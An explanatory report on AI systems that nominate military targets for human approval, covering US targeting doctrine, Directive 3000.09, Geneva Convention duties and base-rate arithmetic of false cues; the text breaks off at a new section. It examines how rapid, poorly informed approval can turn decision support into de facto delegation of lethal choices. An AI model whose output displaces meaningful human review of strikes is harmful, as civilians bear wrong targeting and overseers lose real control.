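# AI that tips and cues human operators in military targeting: speed and the risk of hitting the wrong target

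## What tipping and cueing is, and how a military target is chosen

Tipping and cueing is a surveillance technique in which one source detects and reports something of interest (the tip) and directs another source to look at it more closely (the cue). Satellite operators and armed forces use the technique between sensors, and some armed forces now also use it between software and people. The software searches imagery, intercepted signals and intelligence records, marks an object or a place as a possible target, and shows it to a human operator, sometimes with a suggested weapon. A person still decides whether to attack, so the software is a decision support system rather than an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US commands use to combine data, review possible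 targets and plan strikes.

Supporters say such software helps commanders make faster and better-informed decisions. Critics fear that people who must review a rapid stream of machine suggestions will stop properly evaluating them, and that civilians will die as a result.

### From sensors to people

Tipping and cueing is used because a sensor that covers a wide area usually records little detail, while one that records fine detail covers only a narrow strip. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes the standard arrangement as a pair of satellites, in which one scans a wide area for anomalies and tasks the other to zoom in with a high-resolution imager. The technique is not inherently military, and ESA's 2025 project used whale detection as its test case. It also doesn't require a human operator. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*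 (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) presents a fully automated version, in which the tips come from outside data or earlier satellite images and the cues are new imaging tasks.

Military usage distinguishes the two words more sharply. In the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a tip is a broadcast to everyone who might care about a detection, with no deadline and no expectation that anyone will act on it. A cue is an instruction that the parties agreed on when they planned the mission, usually with a time limit. For example, the crew of a radar aircraft might agree to warn a protected unit of anything that approaches within 5 kilometres, and an aircraft with a video camera then investigates. Planners also set criteria for what deserves a tip, because too many tips would overload the communications network.

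The ministry also describes a longer chain, which starts when someone detects possible enemy radio activity in an area. Long-range imaging shows whether anyone is there, a wide-area radar follows any vehicle that leaves, and the radar then cues a video camera to establish what the moving object is. The doctrine has separate words for how much is known at each point. To detect is to discover that something is present, to recognise is to classify its capability, and to identify is to determine its status, including whether it is friendly or hostile. Software that draws a box around a vehicle and labels it "truck" has detected and partly recognised it, but has not identified it in this sense.

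Each step in the radio-to-video chain adds a new measurement, so the video can show that the radar was wrong. That may no longer hold when software cues a person, because the operator may be looking at the same image that set off the alert, with the software's label already on it. A false tip to a targeting officer does as little harm as one that wastes a satellite picture, if the officer looks properly and rejects it. Much therefore depends on whether the officer's check adds new evidence.

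### From detection to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a since-updated edition of the US manual on joint targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for possible action. The manual separates a target's physical characteristics, such as its location, shape, heat and radar reflection, from its functional ones, meaning what it does, how active it is and what it needs in order to work. Sensors can generally detect the physical characteristics, but the functional ones are often hard to discern, and analysts have to infer them from known facts.

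A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides planning attacks into six phases. Commanders set objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; staff analyse which capabilities suit those targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and staff assess the results. For targets that come up during operations, US joint forces run a shorter sequence within the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI can be used at each step.

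| Step | What people are trying to do | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice something that may be a target | Object detection in imagery, alerts for unusual activity |
| Fix | Establish where it is and what it is | Fusion of several feeds, matching against databases |
| Track | Keep hold of it while it moves | Automatic tracking, cues from one sensor to the next |
| Target | Check it against the law, the rules of engagement and no-strike lists, choose a weapon, approve or refuse | Ranking, language-model summaries, suggestions of weapons and units |
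| Engage | Carry out the attack | Transfer of orders to the firing unit after approval |
| Assess | Work out what the strike did | Comparison of images, summaries of mission reports |

How long this takes depends on whether the target is deliberate or dynamic. Staff prepare deliberate targets in advance from a list, while forces find and act on dynamic targets during operations. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, *Joint Publication 3-60*, called dynamic targets "targets of opportunity."

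*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines each stage of the 72-hour cycle that the US military uses to plan air attacks on deliberate targets. Planners routinely handle hundreds of targets per cycle. Each target needs a weapon, an aircraft to deliver it, a crew, radio frequencies and fuel from a tanker. The target list locks 36 hours before the missions begin. The dynamic process can be far quicker, but it can handle only a few targets because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it. Dozens of known targets that suddenly become urgent fit neither process well, because there are too many to treat as dynamic and it is too late to swap them into the plan.

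The categories also overlap more than their names suggest. Staff may know that an enemy has a mobile missile launcher and plan the attack on it in detail, without knowing where it is until it appears. The Joint Chiefs call such a launcher a time-sensitive target, and forces attack it through the dynamic process. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a revision of the service's targeting doctrine that treats dynamic targeting as a process, not a type of mission, and adds requirements on mitigating civilian harm.

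### The case for speed

Supporters of AI in targeting start from the fact that targets move. The Joint Chiefs list several time constraints on an attacker: when a target will appear, how long it will stay in one place, and how long it can be distinguished from the objects around it. A launcher that has driven into a town and parked among lorries may be impossible to strike, or possible to strike only at much greater risk to the people living there. Speed may therefore improve accuracy as well as give the attacker an advantage, since a position that was right an hour ago may now be wrong.

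The volume of data is also a problem. In 2009 Lieutenant General David Deptula, who ran intelligence and surveillance for the US Air Force, predicted a future of "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". The UK Ministry of Defence still prints that line at the start of its chapter on processing. More cameras do not help a headquarters that has too few people to watch the footage. If software can pick out the few minutes that matter, analysts can spend their time on those.

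The third argument is about competition, and its supporters usually borrow the terms of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop sooner changes the situation while its opponent is still responding to the previous one. On this view, a three-day planning cycle is a weakness in itself. One of the two CSET authors recalls watching General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike targets that his staff already had on file. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made a modern version of this argument in March 2026, during the campaign against Iran. He said that people would always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI tools could reduce work that took hours or even days to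 seconds.

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, also grew out of frustrations in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the programme. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 under General Jack Shanahan, and a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, ran it from day to day. In Manson's account, Cukor had been infuriated that he could not get regular, usable information out of paper-era files about the roadside bombs killing American troops. He wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. An Army corps first tried the resulting platform in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon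 to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported a memo that gave it stable funding as a permanent programme.

The argument from speed is incomplete because software does not speed up every step equally. It can assemble information in seconds, but judging whether a building is still in military use may take as long as before. A headquarters can spend the time it saves on more checking or on more strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of CSET list the risk that leaders will see how quickly the information arrives and underestimate the people and time that the judgement still needs.

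### What the software does

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that the literature has no single clear definition of an AI decision support system. They define one by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface.

The software takes in data ranging from radar tracks and intelligence reports to weather and social media, and keeps it in one continuously updated store. It uses this data to give each user information suited to their job. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units that could intercept them, while an artillery officer gets likely threats in order of priority. Users can build their own displays and arrange the order of their work. The software also automates many of the steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending orders. It shares the store with other authorised headquarters, but each sees only what it is permitted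 to see. It connects directly to older military systems, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

Much of this is moving data between systems rather than artificial intelligence, but it changes where people are involved in the process. In the Army's use of Maven, once a person approves a target, the software passes the target data and the fire order to the system that controls the artillery. This is faster than retyping them and avoids retyping errors. But it may also remove a safeguard, because each person who used to handle the order had a chance to ask a question about it.

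Analysts disagree about how far software should be used in the later steps. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes AI methods for all four stages of the Army's own sequence (decide, detect, deliver, assess), including algorithms that match weapons to targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose weapons and plan the tactics of an air mission, and would use it only to gather information for experienced planners. Crifasi also expects pattern recognition to greatly reduce the time needed to establish a target's function, but he offers no measurement for this, and the Joint Chiefs' manual describes a target's function as hard to discern. He rejects some methods because they cannot explain their results, which he calls a legal obstacle, since commanders answer for each attack. That objection seems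 to apply to much of the deep learning he recommends for detection.

### One lorry, from detection to screen

In an invented example, a drone films a road at the edge of a village. An object detector, a program trained on many labelled images, draws a box around a lorry parked in a yard and labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.87. Fusion software finds that a suspicious radio signal came from within 400 metres of the lorry an hour earlier, and combines the two reports into one entry. A database match adds that the yard is on file as an ammunition store. The commander has given launchers a high priority, so the lorry ranks fourth among 31 candidates. A language model writes a two-sentence summary, and another program lists two artillery units within range.

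The operator sees a symbol on a map, a cropped image, the label, the score, the summary and the two units. The summary reads: "Probable rocket launcher at known ammunition store. Associated radio activity within the past hour."

The screen does not show that the detector's next-best label was "flatbed lorry", or that the long shapes on the back could be drainpipes. The program computes the score of 0.87 from the image. Labels with that score are right 87 per cent of the time only if someone has tested and adjusted the scores under similar conditions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such programs can report wrong classifications with high confidence, and may do badly on terrain or image quality unlike what they trained on. They add that tools to warn an operator automatically when this happens generally do not exist yet.

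The radio signal may have nothing to do with the lorry, and the entry about the ammunition store is three years old. So the summary combines a doubtful label, a guess based on proximity and an old record, and each makes the others look stronger. The operator also cannot see anything the detector scored too low to display. If the threshold is 0.6, a real launcher two streets away with a score of 0.4 will not appear on the screen.

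A screen could be designed to show some of this information, such as the date of the database entry and the runner-up label. According to the CSET paper, good interfaces, together with training and certification, could at least partly counter automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Other facts can't appear on any screen because nobody in the headquarters knows them.

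### Misread sensors and outdated records

Suppose the commander approves the strike and it kills civilians. This could have happened in two quite different ways.

The software may have misidentified what the sensor recorded, and the lorry was actually carrying drainpipes. Or the file may have been out of date, because the army that used the yard moved its ammunition out two years ago, a repair workshop moved in, and nobody updated the file. In that case the detector may have worked perfectly, since the picture shows a walled yard with a long shed at the right coordinates, as the file describes. The Joint Chiefs' manual lists the two problems separately, giving "poor intelligence or inaccurate target identification" as examples of what misinforms targeting.

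Outdated records are an old problem that the Pentagon knows about. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a then newly disclosed manual that warned, in bold type, that failing to exercise due diligence in developing targets could cause strategic damage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how such a failure can happen. Staff have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different commands. When new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack, someone may keep working from the old copy.

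A single shared database would remove that fault, which is a solid argument for the software. But it would not correct a wrong entry in the master copy, which would appear identically on every screen at once.

The remedies also differ. Better training images and sharper cameras reduce misreadings, but they do not help with the yard. It became a target because of its function, which can change without altering the building's shape. Somebody has to check when the entry was last confirmed and look for signs of who uses the place now. Deliberate targets are probably more exposed to stale records, since months or years can pass before anyone acts on a file. Misreading is a greater risk with dynamic targets because there is little time for another look. The lorry in the yard is exposed to both errors. Testing the detector on labelled images would measure how often it mistakes pipes for rockets,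 but its developers could report an excellent result even if the file on the yard were still three years old.

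## Law and policy: decision support and delegated lethal action

Suppose an officer glances at the lorry's entry and approves the strike ten seconds later. US policy counts this as a human decision, because the software only proposed the target and a person with the authority to refuse approved it. Critics answer that the real choice may have come earlier, when the software picked out the lorry, labelled it and put it fourth on a list. In their view, the officer has delegated a lethal decision to a machine that nobody designed to make it. Most government rules concern weapons designed to select targets, and they fit the officer's situation badly.

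### The line in US policy

The central American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version that, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), made the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy on the subject. The directive defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, as weapons that can select and attack targets unaided once activated, and it includes those that an operator can watch and override.

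Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a weapon to look for any tank of that model has not selected a target. The directive explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

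The classification determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop either, as the Washington think tank CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

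The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only nominates targets. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as weapons together with the equipment, services and personnel they need for self-sufficiency, so the status of a platform like Maven, which passes fire orders to artillery, is arguable. This matters because the directive's protections would help the officer looking at the lorry. It requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt, interfaces that trained operators readily understand, and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A headquarters that buys a target-nomination program as ordinary software has no such obligation under this directive. The Pentagon's general AI principles, which the directive reprints, also call for traceable data and testing, but in looser terms.

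The directive also mainly addresses a different failure from the outdated file on the yard. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", chiefly the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a weapon strays from the approved lorry and hits a passing bus, that is clearly an unintended engagement. But an officer who approves an attack on the yard because of a three-year-old record does intend to hit the yard. The definition arguably covers this mistake too, since no officer intends to hit a repair workshop, but most of the safeguards keep a weapon on the target a person chose and do little to ensure that the choice was correct.

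### Human judgment, in and on the loop

Under the directive, designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. This is reasonable, since a sailor facing a salvo of missiles cannot study each one, while an officer working through a list of buildings usually can. But a standard without fixed content is hard to violate. The directive also requires only that a system *allow* judgment. Whether anyone exercises it depends on training, workload and the separate duty of "appropriate care" that the directive places on the people who use the weapon.

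Public debate usually uses two simpler terms. A person "in the loop" makes the final decision to attack, while a person "on the loop" oversees a system that can act without waiting for approval. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, said that it sets out a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle the larger question of autonomy and human control. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are also a poor guide to how much influence the person has. An air-defence operator who is only on the loop but watches the radar closely and knows what an airliner looks like may prevent more mistakes than an officer in the loop who approves a target every ten seconds.

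The Pentagon has begun to plan for less human initiative in targeting. In April 2026 it approved a revised joint targeting doctrine but did not release it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, quotes a new chapter that foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes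 a possible future, but the official's assurance does not cover any later change in practice.

The directive is also due to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

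Tan wants the update to settle how long a human's selection of a target remains valid. In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, because the human's selection is out of date, much like the file on the yard. Tan also wants the directive to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, because its definitions centre on the weapon and much of the automation now happens before anyone aims one.

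### Two routes to a wrong strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two technologies. An autonomous weapon operates only while forces are carrying out a mission. People decide in advance what type of target it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. Decision support can influence almost the whole targeting process, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage, but a person decides on each attack.

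An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The precautions therefore differ. Designers can restrict an autonomous weapon to certain target types, a certain area and a certain length of time, and can give its operator a way to shut it down. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue that the precautions have to concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

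Decision support is safer than an autonomous weapon when the operator catches the mistake. But it lacks some of the limits that apply to an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon might search one valley for an hour, whereas a wrong target nomination can stay in a database for years and reappear in every new plan.

Blanchard and Bruun also show that the same system can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and closer to decision support in another. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target, while in its "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target independently. They conclude that the category can depend on how a force configures and commands a system, and they want policymakers to examine when and how people interact with it. Critics of decision support go further and argue that a heavy enough workload might also turn support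 into autonomy, and that a change in workload is much harder to see than a change of mode.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of armed conflict has no special rule for decision support. Its duties fall on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out those duties most fully. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It still accepts distinction and the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

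Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which is to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because of that last phrase, an old record is a legal problem as well as a practical one. The yard would ordinarily have stopped being a military objective when the army left, whatever the database contains.

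Under Articles 50 and 52, an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. States disagree about how much doubt triggers these presumptions. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it stated that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Until 2023, the Pentagon's manual on the law of war stated that customary law contained no such presumption. The revised manual instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

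Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must refrain from an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain understands "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

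These rules work only if the person who decides knows when an identification is in doubt. In the case of the lorry, the summary left out both the detector's runner-up label and the age of the database entry, so the officer had no reason to doubt the identification or to apply the presumption in favour of civilians.

A confidence score does not solve this, because the treaty sets no numerical threshold, and a score of 0.87 describes how well an image fits a label, not whether the object contributes to military action. The gap between the score and the legal test is wider when the target is a person. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark someone as a potential target because data on his daily behaviour resembles data on other suspects. The legal question is whether he is a combatant or is taking a direct part in the hostilities. A fighter's brother or the man who delivers his groceries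 might move around and make calls much as the fighter does.

The duty to verify can become more demanding as software improves. If an officer can pull up the date of a database entry in two seconds, checking it is feasible in nearly every attack, and the officer has less excuse for not looking than a commander who had to send a clerk to an archive.

### How support could become delegation

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that these systems are benign because they merely assist people. They examine reports of the Israeli military's use of such software, including Lavender, since October 2023, and argue that it is now part of the central work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They conclude that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.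 Some witnesses similarly told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The argument starts with how the software limits the officer's options. The officer in the example chooses among 31 candidates and has no say over which objects the software left out. The ranking can also influence where the officer looks first. The officer can reject the lorry, but cannot easily ask whether the launcher two streets away would be a better target, because the detector scored it too low to display.

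The officer may also be unable to see the reasons for an identification. A human analyst who writes "probable rocket launcher" can explain what the shape on the back looked like and admit to being unsure. A neural network outputs a label and a score, and a language model that summarises them may write a fluent justification that has little to do with how the detector reached its result.

Checking who uses the yard might take an hour of drone footage or a call to someone who knows the village. If the officer has thirty seconds, they can only agree or refuse on instinct, and automation bias makes agreement more likely.

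Each of these conditions also occurs in wars without AI. Staff officers have always framed choices for generals, intelligence services protect their sources, and soldiers often decide in seconds. The argument depends on the combination, because an officer who cannot see the alternatives, the reasons or any fresh evidence has no way to discover that a nomination is wrong, however conscientious the officer is. If such officers approve nearly everything that appears, then whoever set the display threshold at 0.6, possibly an engineer who has never read Article 50, has also set how much doubt the whole headquarters accepts in practice.

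Article 57 gives some support to this worry because it binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. A traditional target file passes through several analysts and planners, each of whom has a legal duty to verify the target and can object. When software does their work, fewer people with that duty handle the file. The officer at the end of the process may have to carry out, alone and in less time, checks that a team used to share.

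### The reply that a commander still decides

Defenders of the software answer some of these objections well by pointing out that commanders have never examined most of the evidence themselves. Commanders rely on analysts, who in turn rely on sensors and informants, but a general who trusts a briefing still makes the decision. A named commander approves the attack and answers for it. On this view, the law restricts conduct rather than tools, so deliberately attacking a family's home is unlawful whether the attacker found it with software or binoculars.

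Relying on a machine is not unlawful in itself. If the software finds real launchers and keeps houses off the target list, a commander who ignores it may take worse precautions than one who uses it. Critics should compare AI-assisted targeting with the spreadsheets and tired analysts it replaces, rather than with an ideal human review.

The law also regulates the tools used in war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and new means or methods of warfare for legality before using them, though lawyers can argue about whether target-nomination software is a means or method of warfare.

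The claim about accountability is weaker than it appears. International criminal law punishes people who intentionally attack civilians, and courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who honestly believed a misleading screen may therefore have committed no crime. The state can still owe compensation for what its forces did, but that does not make a named person answer for the decision. The software also supplies much of the information on which a court would judge the officer, so a more convincing screen gives the officer a better defence.

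The best response to that problem is the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. An officer who could have opened the original image or waited for another drone pass, but did neither, cannot rely on the summary alone. Much then depends on whether the headquarters actually gave the officer the time and means to check, a factual question that neither the software's specification nor the signature on the order can settle.

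### Signs that would separate the two cases

Several of these facts are observable, at least to someone with access to a headquarters' records.

| Sign | Suggests support | Suggests delegation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per target | Reviewers slow down for doubtful or high-risk cases | Reviewers spend the same few seconds on every case | Colleagues may have spent hours on the file beforehand |
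| Rejection rate | Reviewers turn some nominations down and record why | Reviewers approve nearly everything | Very accurate software would also produce few rejections |
| Access to evidence | Reviewers open the original images, dates and sources | Reviewers see only a label, a score and a summary | Access is worth little if nobody has time to use it |
| New evidence | Someone checks with a source the software did not use | The reviewer looks again at the image behind the alert | Two sources may both rely on the same old record |
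| Freedom to wait | Officers can delay or refuse without penalty | Superiors demand a set number of targets | An enemy about to fire creates real urgency |

The rejection rate is the easiest of these to misread. If reviewers reject 2 per cent of nominations, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. A force could find out by planting nominations it knows to be false in training exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. A low overall rate would be reassuring only if they caught most of the planted errors.

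The law's standard of feasibility should also take into account why time is short. A crew defending itself against an incoming missile has only seconds to decide because the enemy chose when to attack. A headquarters that gives its officers seconds per target because it wants to strike 500 buildings by the weekend has created the pressure itself, and could attack more slowly or assign more reviewers.

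Most of these signs are easier to record with software than on paper. Software can log when an officer opened a file, which images the officer looked at, and how long passed before approval. But this only helps people who can see the logs, and armed forces rarely publish them.

### Who should set the limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict all others. It also holds that humans must keep control over decisions to use force. That principle would extend to decision support, although the ICRC's treaty proposal centres on weapons. Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response. It welcomed the additional design constraints and review requirements but objected to changes in the definitions. According to the group, dozens of states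 are interested in a treaty that would require "meaningful human control". Tan thinks that phrase is as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own. The Pentagon maintains that human judgment remains at the centre of every targeting decision, and that the proper level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to bar the Pentagon by contract from using them for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down in early 2026, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general government policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to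 limit how the government uses their products. The dispute attracted wide attention but was largely not about decision support. A restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not, by its terms, stop anyone from using a model to rank targets for an officer to approve.

International talks have the same gap. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.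 The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

The convention works by consensus, so broad support is not enough to adopt binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, based partly on Reuters reporting. Even the treaty most states wanted might not cover targeting software, since the mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons.

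Blanchard and Bruun see three options for states: bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. Adding it to the existing talks would make use of years of work on human control, but it would also greatly widen the subject for a forum that already struggles to agree on weapons. A separate process would start with a clean agenda but no agreed definitions. Dorsey and Bo likewise urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, whichever forum they use.

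The US Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both requirements concern weapons that select their own targets. Neither would apply if a headquarters went from ten machine-nominated strikes a day to several hundred, with an officer approving each one.

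## The arithmetic of speed, error and human review

A headquarters that goes from ten strikes a day to several hundred may hit more civilians by mistake, even if its software and its officers both become more accurate. It may instead hit fewer, if working faster keeps it from firing at places the enemy has already left. The arithmetic below shows when each result occurs. Inputs without a named source are hypothetical.

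### Base rates and false cues

Three numbers determine how many cues are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of military objects that the software flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilian objects that it flags. The base rate is the share of examined objects that are military.

Suppose the software searches a town with 1,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 50 are military. It has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it flags 45 of the 50 and misses five. Its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, so it flags an average of 47.5 of the 950 civilian objects. The operator receives 92.5 cues, and about 51 per cent of them are wrong, even though the software classifies almost 95 per cent of the objects correctly.

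Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the probability that a flagged object really is military is:

P(military | flagged) = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For the town this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 per cent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the term "base-rate trap" for this problem. Rare targets produce mostly false cues, because even a small percentage of a very large number of civilian objects is a lot of objects. The same software gives very different results in different places:

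| Where it searches | Military objects per 1,000 | True cues | False cues | Share of cues that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured column in open country | 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| Town near the front | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| City far from the fighting | 5 | 4.5 | 49.75 | 92% |

If half of a developer's test images show military vehicles, 95 per cent of the software's cues will therefore be right, but when a commander uses the same software in the town, half of its cues will be wrong. Both figures are correct, because military vehicles are rarer in the town than in the test images. Psychologists call the tendency to overlook such differences base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened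 have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a system wrongly classifies as targets, but some of his examples use it for the share of proposed targets that are wrong. In the town, the first figure is 5 per cent and the second is 51 per cent. A figure from Gaza is ambiguous in the same way. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites a press report that the Israeli military tolerated a misidentification rate of 10 per cent in its Lavender software. If that means 10 per cent of the people flagged, 1,000 cues include 100 civilians. If it meant 10 per cent of all civilians, a district with 100,000 civilians would produce 10,000 false cues.

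Staff can reduce false cues by requiring a higher score before the software displays a cue, but they then miss more real targets. In the town, a stricter threshold might lower the sensitivity to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent. That leaves 30 true cues and 4.75 false ones, so only 14 per cent are wrong, but the software misses 20 of the 50 military objects. In Wolf's starker example, 99 per cent of the people who fit a profile completely are fighters but only half of all fighters fit it completely, so an army that requires a complete match makes few mistakes but misses half the fighters.

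### What a reviewer removes

If a careful reviewer of the original threshold's 92.5 cues rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones, 40.5 true approvals and 4.75 false ones remain. About 10 per cent of approvals are then wrong. If a hurried reviewer also rejects 10 per cent of the true cues but only half of the false ones, 23.75 false approvals remain and about 37 per cent of approvals are wrong.

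Odds make it easier to see what each step contributes. Before the search, the odds that any given object is military are 1 to 19. The software is 18 times as likely to flag a military object as a civilian one (90 per cent against 5), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 19. The careful reviewer is nine times as likely to approve a true cue as a false one, so approval raises the odds to 162 to 19. The hurried reviewer's approval multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

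Good software therefore can't easily make up for bad review. The hurried reviewer lets through five times as many false cues as the careful one. To offset that, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, a large technical improvement that would leave civilians only as safe as they were with careful review at the 5 per cent rate.

### Minutes per target

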